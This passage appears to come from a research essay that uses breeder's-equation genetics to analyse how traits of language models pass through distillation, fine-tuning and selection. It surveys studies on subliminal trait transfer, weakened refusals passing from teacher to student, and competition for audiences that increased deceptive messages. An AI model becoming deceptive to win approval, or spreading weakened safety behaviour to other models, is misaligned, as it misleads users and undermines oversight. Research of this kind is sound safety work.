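The breeder's equation then becomes R = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the selection differentials for base models and teachers. Suppose b₁ is 0.3 and b₂ is 0.5, and developers choose base models whose caution is 0.10 above average but teachers whose caution is 0.10 below average, because the most capable teachers happen to be less cautious. The predicted response is (0.3 × 0.10) − (0.5 × 0.10) = −0.02. A researcher who knew only the source of the weights would calculate only the first term and predict a rise of 0.03.

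In practice, that researcher would probably get the slope wrong as well. If cautious base models tend to be paired with cautious teachers, a regression on the base alone attributes part of the teacher's influence to the base. If base and teacher scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.6, the estimated slope would be 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, twice the true value of 0.3.

Estimating the missing slope, b₂, requires students of different teachers. DeepSeek's own six distilled models, four with Qwen weights and two with Llama weights, all have DeepSeek-R1 as their teacher, so they cannot be used to estimate it.

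### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the teacher's answers don't show it. For example, a student trained only on number sequences written by a model with a preference for owls may come to prefer owls too.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They filtered out anything that was not a properly formatted list of numbers and trained a student, which started from the same model as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. They trained a control student on numbers the same model generated without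 the prompt. The control matters because fine-tuning on any numbers might change which animals a model names.

The largest reported effect came from a new category, politicians. The control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%. By contrast, students trained on numbers from teachers that loved the elephant, the dog or the tiger were less likely than the control to name that animal. Students based on Gemma showed a weaker effect than those based on Qwen, and students based on Ministral showed almost none.

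A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda-loving teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50. Traits can also pass through paraphrased text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text without changing its meaning, and two of five traits passed strongly to the student, two passed weakly, and one did not pass detectably.

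### What the transmission rate is conditional on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, propose a ratio for such results:

τ = (student − control student) / (teacher with the trait − teacher without it)

τ is 0 if nothing passed to the student and 1 if everything did. With only two teachers, τ is the slope of the line through two points when students are plotted against teachers, so it measures heritability. The transmission rate doesn't subtract the control, but for Trump it is nearly the same as τ because the control student almost never named him. If the teacher always named him, both are about 0.78.

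The transmission rate and τ differ more for the wolf. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers, against 8.9% for the untreated model. If the teacher always named the wolf, the transmission rate was 0.50 and τ was (50.4 − 8.9)/(100 − 8.9) = 0.46.

Nief and colleagues also show how much such a figure depends on the set-up. Their students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter, whose size is called its rank. All the students below started from Qwen2.5-7B and were trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for wolves.

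| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Adapter rank | Answers naming the wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's standard prompt | The same | 8 | 20.8% |
| Qwen's standard prompt | The same | 32 | 50.4% |
| Qwen's standard prompt | The same | 512 | 10.3% |
| Qwen's standard prompt | None | 32 | 12.9% |
| A prompt calling the model ChatGPT | The same | 8 | 97.9% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. That seems right for number sequences and animals, but many developers fine-tune with adapters, so the condition under which the effect appeared is common. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) identifies another influence in its title. Regularization is a group of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

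A published rate of 0.5 thus applies to one combination of trait, base model, training method and test. Even then, a single rate may miss a teacher trait's effect on other traits in the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". A researcher who tested only for emerald would conclude that little had passed on. The paper therefore replaces the single rate with a matrix of the effects of each teacher trait on each student trait.

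### How far a shared starting model is necessary

Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed, and a result they proved helps explain why. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as judged by the teacher's training objective. The proof does not cover students with other starting weights. A shared start also does not guarantee a large effect, as the Ministral results show.

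Later work found that traits can also transfer between different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this can happen if the teacher answers a broad range of questions, though transfer is most consistent within one base model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes datasets of open-ended answers that transferred biases between the Gemma and GPT model families. Filters did not reliably remove those biases, even when given a description of what to look for.

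*Darwin's LLMs*, a blog essay by bturtel on natural selection in AI, argues that subliminal learning could spread traits through a population much faster than reproduction, because models train on internet text, which other models can write. The exceptions make this route more plausible than the number experiments alone did. But the students in those experiments trained only on one teacher's output. On the internet, that output would be mixed with text from people and many other models, and nobody has measured how much of a trait survives such mixing.

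A trait can even pass to a student that never sees the source's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden trait scored the student's answers, and the student trained on those answers. In some of the 48 combinations of student, judge and material, the trait reached the student through the scores. A model can therefore have different sources for its weights, training text and rewards, and a regression would need a slope for each.

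### Cross-tuning and cross-fostering

The controlled experiments above vary the teacher but hold the base model fixed, so they can't compare the two influences. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both the base model and the fine-tuning data to compare their influence on 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which rewording the options without changing their content changes the choice. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each usually fine-tuned on its own set of instructions and answers. They trained each model on its own set and on the other's, three times per combination, and called the swap cross-tuning.

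Cross-tuning resembles cross-fostering in animal breeding. A mother normally gives her young both genes and care, so a resemblance to her could come from either. Breeders therefore move some newborns to unrelated mothers and see which mother they grow up to resemble. In cross-tuning, the base model corresponds to the birth mother and the fine-tuning data to the foster mother. This separates the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data, which usually come from the same company.

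Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. They don't report what share of the variation followed the base, but one can estimate it from a statistic that they do report, the Calinski–Harabasz index C, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. For two groups and n models,

share of variation between groups = C / (C + n − 2)

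Here n is 12, or 14 if the comparison included the two original fine-tuned models.

| Models grouped by | C | Estimated share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.75 | 19–22% |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.65 | 12–14% |
| Random labels | 1.07 | 8–10% |

With so few models, grouping them at random already accounts for almost a tenth of the variation. Above that level, the base model accounts for 10 to 12 percentage points and the fine-tuning data for about 4. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate primarily in pretraining, the long first phase of training that produces the base model. The comparison supports this in that the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. But about two thirds of the variation came from chance differences between training runs or from particular combinations of base model and data.

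Averaging several runs removes some of that noise and makes the pattern in individual biases clearer. T5 scored 0.50 for one form of belief bias after its usual fine-tuning, while OLMo scored −0.32. After the swap, most models based on T5 stayed positive and most based on OLMo stayed negative. Itzhak and colleagues had chosen the two bases partly because they differed in this way. Grouping by base also worked better among Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned by training all the weights, so the result does not depend on adapters.

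The 19–22% figure can't be used in a breeder's equation for Hugging Face as a whole, because it depends on how much the two bases and the two datasets differed. Comparing two sizes of Qwen would have shown a smaller effect of the base, and using a dataset full of deliberately biased answers would have shown a larger effect of the data. Heritability in animals is similarly lower when the herd studied is genetically uniform.

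### Refusals, values and style after further training

König and colleagues measured how refusal of harmful requests, a trait that matters more for safety than a favourite animal, passes from teacher to student. Refusal corresponds largely to one direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. König and colleagues subtracted that direction at different strengths to make teachers that refused less and less. Each teacher answered the same 1,000 harmless requests, and students from the same base model trained on the answers. The researchers then gave teachers and students 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and counted how often the prompts succeeded.

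| Base model | Unsafe answers, teacher | Unsafe answers, student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (control student: 6%) | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B (control student: 2%) | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The rate rises with the strength of the trait in the teacher. For Llama it is close to zero until the teacher has lost most of its refusals, so no single slope describes the relationship. The individual values are also uncertain. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the student at 60% is about 50% to 69%, so τ could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.72 before allowing for error in the other three numbers.

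Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken good behaviour even without a damaged teacher. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour over to settings where it was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose by at least 26 percentage points in every model, from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. The rate for privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

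This shift is transmission bias, and it does not show that heritability was low. The models differed by less than three points before fine-tuning, so there was little difference to inherit. The size of the shift is specific to training data designed to produce this confusion, though *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that refusal deteriorates when developers fine-tune models for other tasks.

Style seems more durable. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied twelve public models that other groups had made from two of DeepSeek's smaller distilled models. They compared how often certain sequences of nouns, verbs and other word types occur. On both mathematical and conversational prompts, DeepSeek-R1 was the closest of ten candidate teachers for all twelve models, but it was not the closest for the original Qwen models.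 Ten of the twelve had been trained further without any new answers from DeepSeek-R1.

Their test shows that a trace of the teacher remained, but not how much. The twelve models are not independent evidence, because they come from only two parents. On one set of mathematical prompts, seven of the twelve resembled DeepSeek-R1 more than their distilled parent did, but on another set only three did. Jang and colleagues also found that, in some cases, more fine-tuning made the earlier teacher unrecoverable. In Dream-7B, traces of two teachers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both survived through four later versions.

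### Chains of several steps

If each step passes on 0.6 of a difference, 0.36 of it remains after two steps, about 0.22 after three, and about 0.006 after ten. This calculation relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the rate is the same at every step, whatever happened at earlier ones, and that nothing else brings the trait back.

König and colleagues' figures suggest that the transmission rate can fall along a chain. Their Qwen teacher with 92% unsafe answers produced a student with 60%. If that student became a teacher, its closest match in the table would be the teacher at 59%, whose student gave 25%. The closest match to that second student is the teacher at 23%, whose student gave 12%. Three steps would therefore leave an excess of 6 points over the control, or 7% of the original 88. A constant rate of 0.61 would have left 23% of the original excess. The comparison assumes that a student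 with weakened refusals teaches in the same way as a model with a direction subtracted, which nobody has tested.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran actual chains and found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those sequences, had it write the next set, and continued this way for ten generations. Across three chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original model, before fine-tuning, never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

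The first step passed on 0.556 of the trait, and the later steps passed on about 0.90 each. One reason for the difference is that the original teacher learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers. Extrapolating from an experiment with only the first step would have predicted that 0.3% of the trait remained at the tenth generation, an underestimate of about 75-fold.

The three chains are not typical, however. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because their teachers' output passed the filter well. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in random choices during training. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Some teachers kept writing words instead of numbers, and one of these transmitted nothing. An average over all possible teachers would probably show less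 transmission.

Vo and colleagues also found that a trait can persist without showing in a model's answers. All the students had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt. Without it, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still differed from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. When they added a student's activation difference to an untreated model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, also without the system prompt. Recessive genes are similar in that a carrier can pass them on without showing the trait. It is still unknown whether a model that doesn't show a trait can pass it on. If it can, a rate that counts only visible traits will make some lineages appear to have lost a trait that later reappears.

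Useful traits may return in a similar way. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models whose safety behaviour had weakened under fine-tuning. With further training on alignment data, they recovered that behaviour much faster than they had first learned it.

The rate can also exceed 1. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on their predecessors' output, which in this case openly showed the trait. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. When each generation restarted from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded, and with enough training data one lasted 20 cycles. A trait grew markedly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents, usually as the text became less coherent. Small changes could reverse the outcome. Superstitious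 optimism grew in one series that began with 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

Traits often grew stronger when each generation started from the previous one's weights and was trained to prefer that model's answers to the original model's. Commercial developers may be doing something closer to this when they keep updating one model on user feedback. The loss of a trait between separate models is weak evidence of how traits change in a model updated this way.

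A trait can also enter from outside the chain. Suppose a derivative has a trait with probability 0.6 if its parent has it and 0.1 if not, because some models learn it from a popular dataset regardless of their parents. The probability that a descendant has the trait falls from 1 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 over three generations, then settles at 0.20 instead of zero. By the tenth generation, nearly all the models with the trait have it because of the dataset. Two of the twelve descendants that Jang and colleagues studied had trained on further answers from DeepSeek-R1, so their resemblance to it cannot be attributed to inheritance from the distilled parent alone.

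### Copying between competitors

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using the companies' model outputs to train competing models. Both companies reported in 2026 that others had tried to collect outputs for that purpose, as Jang and colleagues note. Anthropic published its account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February.

Reports like these are evidence that some models have two-source descent that their makers don't declare. If such a report counts the suspicious queries, the count is closer to a measure of the teacher's fitness than of how much of the teacher went into another model. It reflects how often someone tried to copy from the teacher, much as a download count does for weights, but it can also rise just because the company gets better at detecting these queries.

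The same volume of data can also lead to very different amounts of transmission. Vo and colleagues had their teachers write 30,000 sequences for each first student. Their filter would leave about 440 usable examples at one extreme and 29,000 at the other. A competitor who collects a million answers may also discard most of them, and nobody outside the company would know. Even with the number of examples held constant at 10,000, Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen and almost none in Ministral.

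More data does not raise every score. OpenThoughts lists 800,000 training examples for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, seven times as many as for OpenThinker-32B. DeepSeek's model did better on a mathematics competition, with 76.7% against 66.0%, but worse on graduate-level science questions, with 57.6% against 61.6%. The two models started from slightly different versions of Qwen, so the amount of data is not the only difference between them. Neither test measures caution or honesty, which could transfer at different rates.

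Estimating a transmission rate from a suspected case requires the student's score on a trait before and after training on the copied answers, the teacher's score, and ideally a control student with similar training from another source. The company that reports the copying has the teacher and the query logs, but the competitor has the earlier version of the student and any control.

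## Controlled evolution of language-model agents

In a laboratory population, one researcher can hold all the records that outside the lab are scattered among companies. The researcher knows every parent and offspring, can test each for any trait, and wrote the rule that decides which ones are copied. The researcher can therefore check estimates of selection or inheritance against a known answer. The single-step distillation experiments controlled the parent and the trait but involved no selection, which the experiments below add.

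### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of twenty agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while another had no such fine but charged one unit for every token an agent wrote.

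Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt when their balance fell below zero. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rule or their results, and they remembered nothing between rounds, so they could not adapt their answers to the market. Claude could not do so either when it rewrote the prompts.

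In the accuracy market, an agent gained 100 units for a right answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. A newcomer went bankrupt after three wrong answers in a row. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and one that wrote 309, the initial average, went bankrupt in its fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed to new agents, but no prompt had an advantage. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

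| | Accuracy market | Token market | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founders with descendants in the last round | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage in the last round | 47% | 93% | 32% |

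### How much of the rise was selection

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where there was no selection, apparently because Claude tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them. This transmission bias could account for up to half of the rise in the accuracy market. Without the neutral condition, one would credit the whole rise to selection.

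The neutral rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests, which raised its p-value from 0.039 to 0.117. But a real effect of this size can easily fail to reach significance in ten runs, so 29 points is a better estimate of the bias than zero.

The token market seems to have selected more strongly than the accuracy market when each is compared with the neutral condition instead of its own starting point. From start to finish, accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market. But the neutral condition ended at 67% accuracy, and the accuracy market ended 27 points above that while the token market ended 57 points below it. Selection in the token market had to overcome a bias toward higher accuracy.

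Half is probably an overestimate, because a prompt can be rewritten only when an agent is replaced, and the neutral condition replaced 2.7 times as many agents as the accuracy market. By the last round, a typical prompt was about 2.4 rewritings away from its founder's prompt in the neutral condition, but only about 0.9 in the accuracy market. If the bias grows in proportion to the number of rewritings, it contributed about 11 points in the accuracy market, or a fifth of the rise. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the higher replacement rate to avoid underestimating the bias. A control that removed agents at each market's own rate would give a more exact estimate.

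Many experiments lack such a control. Pilgrim and colleagues point to earlier work by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents played a donation game for ten generations and the better-performing half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. Either change could have come from how each model wrote new strategies, regardless of which agents survived.

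### Founders and their descendants

The lineage counts show selection more clearly in the token market than in the accuracy market. The token market and the neutral condition replaced agents at almost the same rate, but every agent in the last round descended from a single founder in eight of ten token-market runs and in none of the neutral runs.

An average of 5.1 founders still had descendants in the accuracy market, compared with 6.7 in the neutral condition. Because the accuracy market replaced far fewer agents, a standard calculation for random replacement predicts about ten surviving lineages there and about six in the neutral condition. By that comparison, selection removed about half of the lineages that would have survived under random replacement.

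Estimating s only for the eventual winner can make a lineage look favoured when it isn't, because random drift always leaves some lineage in the lead. Each founder began as one agent in twenty. Applying the log-odds formula to the average final shares of the largest lineages gives an s of about 0.23 per round in the token market, 0.12 in the accuracy market and 0.09 in the neutral condition, where the true s was zero by design. Estimates for Qwen have the same weakness, since it attracted attention by winning, but the effect should be much smaller where thousands of developers choose independently.

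Pilgrim and colleagues do not report heritability, but they published the prompts and transcripts needed to estimate it. The accuracy scores from the market would be too noisy, because an agent that went bankrupt after three rounds answered only three questions. Errors in the parents' scores flatten the slope when offspring's scores are regressed on them. A researcher could instead test every stored prompt on a hundred new problems and run the regression on those scores.

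### A trait that nobody paid for

Accuracy fell in the token market because agents that write out their working make fewer mistakes but use more tokens. The market did not penalise wrong answers, so selection on accuracy itself did not cause the fall. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. When selection on one trait changes another that is inherited with it, biologists call the second change a correlated response. Its predicted size is the selection differential on the first trait multiplied by the slope of the offspring's second trait on the parents' first.

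The evolved prompts show the mechanism. Prompts in the token market told the agent that it was "a silent calculator" or forbade it to show any steps, while those in the accuracy market told it to work step by step and check its calculations.

The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model, not the market. A researcher could have measured the correlation before selection began and predicted that charging for tokens would reduce accuracy. The size of the fall would have been harder to predict. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 0.44 percentage points for each additional token. At that rate, the token market's drop of 149 tokens should have lowered accuracy by 65 points, which was impossible because accuracy started at only 37%. Accuracy actually fell by 0.18 points per token, so a slope measured in one range of a trait may not hold in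 another.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish AI that Hendrycks predicts, but stress that no agent was pursuing its own interest. Boudry could reply that the researchers wrote the market rules and simply bred for the wrong thing. Both descriptions fit, and under either one the agents lost a useful trait because customers paid for answers without checking them. The loss involved no deception or desire to escape. Real customers check some work, so the result is most relevant to tasks where checking is difficult or too expensive.

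Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted some settings, including the rewriting instruction, in a pilot. Their experiment shows that this kind of evolution can happen, but not how fast it would happen under other conditions.

### A judge that chooses the training data

Selection can also act on the answers of a single model. Developers increasingly have a model write several answers, use a judge (often another model) to pick the best ones, and train the model on them. A small experiment from July 2026 used methods from population genetics to measure this process. The experimenter first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B either to prefer risky gambles or to produce insecure code.

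In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, and the judge kept two for training. The experimenter then measured the trait again with new prompts. For gambling, the trait was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was how insecure the model made its own coding habits sound, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Animal breeders would predict the selection differential in such a loop as

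S = i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates, and r is the correlation between the trait and the breeder's ranking. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen candidates rank above the average, in standard deviations. The experiment used only r, called agreement, and σ, called spread. Across 367 rounds, the product of the two explained 80% of the variation in the actual differences between the kept answers and all the candidates.

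Spread times agreement approximates S without the intensity i because i happens to be close to 1 in this design. The best two of six draws from a normal distribution average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge kept only the best of six, i would be 1.27, and if it kept the best two of twenty, i would be 1.64. In both cases, spread times agreement would underestimate S.

The 80% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because agreement was calculated from the judge's scores for the same answers it was choosing between, so the product was bound to come close to the result. The remaining error comes partly from traits that are not normally distributed. Suppose three of six answers choose the risky gamble and the judge always prefers risk. The spread is 0.5, the agreement is 1, and the kept answers average 0.5 above the mean, as the formula predicts. If five of the six are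 risky, the formula predicts that the kept answers will average 0.37 above the mean, but the largest possible difference is 0.17.

The experiment's rule for predicting the response to selection set the model's next score equal to the average score of the kept answers it trained on, which is a heritability of 1 in the breeder's equation. Over 340 rounds, the rule was off by 0.081 on average, while predicting no change was off by 0.128, so the rule removed just over a third of the error. A fitted slope would have shown whether the model's next score usually fell short of the kept answers' average or overshot it.

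The more demanding test was to forecast a whole run from first-round measurements. The average error in the final score was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. That baseline is weak because the loops moved the trait a long way, so anyone who knew which direction the judge preferred could also have done much better. The forecast ranges were reasonable but somewhat wide, with 89% of final scores falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. The ranges in the virus forecasts were too narrow.

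Most of the remaining error arose because agreement changed during a run. A judge's preferences depend on the answers it has to choose from, and each round of training changes the next set of answers. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, the trait rose in some and fell in others. A forecast that assumed agreement stayed at its first-round value could not predict this difference.

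Two trials, each run once, suggest that experimenters can also use spread and agreement to steer a model. In one, the trait had stopped changing because the candidates had become nearly identical. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and selection moved the trait again. In the other, a model had become strongly risk-seeking. It became less so after the experimenter replaced the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer.

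### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) used a similar procedure to test whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign messages for a political candidate or two social media posts about a news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the one they preferred. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. They had the trained and untrained models compete before the same kind of audience, and used GPT-4o to look for false statements.

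| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages flagged as false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% to 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% to 6.64% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six rows. El and Zou conclude that models become less honest as they compete more successfully, much as OpenAI's user tests had favoured a flattering GPT-4o. But the rows do not fit that explanation well. Qwen's sales pitches became barely more appealing, yet the share that misled customers rose by 57%, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

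Some of the relative increases also rest on very few messages. Each test used 1,024 items, so the 57% rise was an increase from about nine misleading pitches to about fifteen. El and Zou report in their abstract a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, an increase of one or two pitches.

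Selection alone may not explain the largest change, which was in Qwen's social media posts. If 1.66% of posts are false, about 3.3% of pairs contain at least one false post. Even if the audience had preferred the false post in every such pair, only 3.3% of the training posts would have been false. The trained model's rate was 4.0%, an excess of about seven posts, which could be chance. If the excess is real, training added falsehoods, and that effect belongs in the transmission term of the Price identity. El and Zou's second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, raised the rate to 4.8%.

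A neutral control would help to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of fine-tuning itself. For this control, another copy of each model would be trained on a randomly chosen message from every pair. The controls in the subliminal learning experiments served the same purpose. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones, and the two training methods with each other, but they describe no such control, so their results combine the two effects.

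The gain in appeal carried over to people. Human participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, may punish invented claims, but a single choice between two descriptions gives them little opportunity to do so.

The side effects depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, by averages of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. In the breeder's formula, this probably means that the second audience's preferences correlated differently with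 each trait.

### Fitness calculated from game payoffs

In other studies, researchers have models play a game, treat the winnings as fitness, and calculate which model would spread if agents imitated successful ones, without training or copying any model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this with five commercial models. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, they lose it all with a probability set in advance.

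Huynh and colleagues first recorded how much each model earned in groups of different compositions. They then simulated a population in which an agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more the other agent earns and β is the strength of selection.

The winner depended on population size. With six agents, who all played in one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. With thirty agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Gemini almost always contributed exactly its fair share of 20 units.

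This is because players in the same group face the same risk of loss, so whoever contributes less earns more. If the pool falls short and the risk of loss is 90%, a player who gave 18 units can expect to keep 2.2, while one who gave 20 can expect to keep 2.0. In a larger population, agents also compare themselves with members of other groups, such as a group of six fair contributors who reach the target and keep 20 units each. Selection is therefore frequency-dependent, because a model's fitness depends on which other models it meets.

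*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) increased the number of players in each game from 4 to 64 and found that selfish strategies took over when groups were large. With groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the three games. The large-group result seems to be the opposite of what Huynh and colleagues found, but they kept six players per game and increased the population around them.

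These calculations assume much of what the other experiments measure. Copies are exact, so heritability is 1 and there is no transmission bias apart from rare newcomers. The calculations also assume the strength of selection, β. In a large population, the imitation rule gives s = tanh(βΔ/2) per generation, where Δ is the difference in earnings between two models and a generation is as many comparisons as there are agents. If Δ is 2, s is 0.76 when β is 1, the value Huynh and colleagues used, but only 0.10 when β is 0.1. They report that their winners were stable under stronger selection, but not under weak selection or when they removed one of the five models.

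Winnings in a game measure fitness only if they affect which models people copy. Grok 4.20 earned less than its partners in these games because it contributed the most, but a developer choosing a model for office software would have no reason to care about that. Payoff-based studies can show which behaviour would spread under a stated rule. The audience in El and Zou's study was simulated, but it did determine what the next model learned.

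### Adapting the methods to real markets

Researchers cannot make developers choose base models at random, but two experiments could partly substitute for this neutral condition. A company that trains its next version from the winner of a user test could also train a small successor from a randomly chosen candidate. Comparing the two successors would show the effect of the users' choice. For open-weight models, researchers could fine-tune a random sample of base models with the tools and datasets that developers commonly use. The average change in caution or honesty would estimate the transmission bias without the influence of popularity.

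Geneticists also track stretches of DNA that have no effect on the organism, to see how much change occurs without selection. Arbitrary habits of a model, such as its favourite animal, could serve the same purpose. Researchers would need to track many habits, perhaps a hundred, because any single one can spread along with a successful model that happens to have it. If caution changed no more than these habits typically did, there would be little reason to attribute the change to selection for caution.

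Measuring traits in every generation matters because selection can change direction between the first and last measurements. Suppose the spread of a trait is always 0.2, while the selectors' agreement with it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 over four rounds. Multiplying spread by agreement gives changes of 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.02, a total of 0.16. A forecast from the first round alone would be 0.40. Comparing only the first and last models would not reveal the reversal. As with the selection differential, the measurements must include the rejected candidates.

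Agreement can fall because users' tastes have changed or because they are choosing between different models. A company could distinguish these causes by keeping two old versions and repeating the same user test on them every few months. If users' preference between the old versions stays the same while the trait stops predicting which new version they choose, the fall is due to changes in the models rather than in users' tastes. Two versions differ in many traits, so several such pairs would be better than one.
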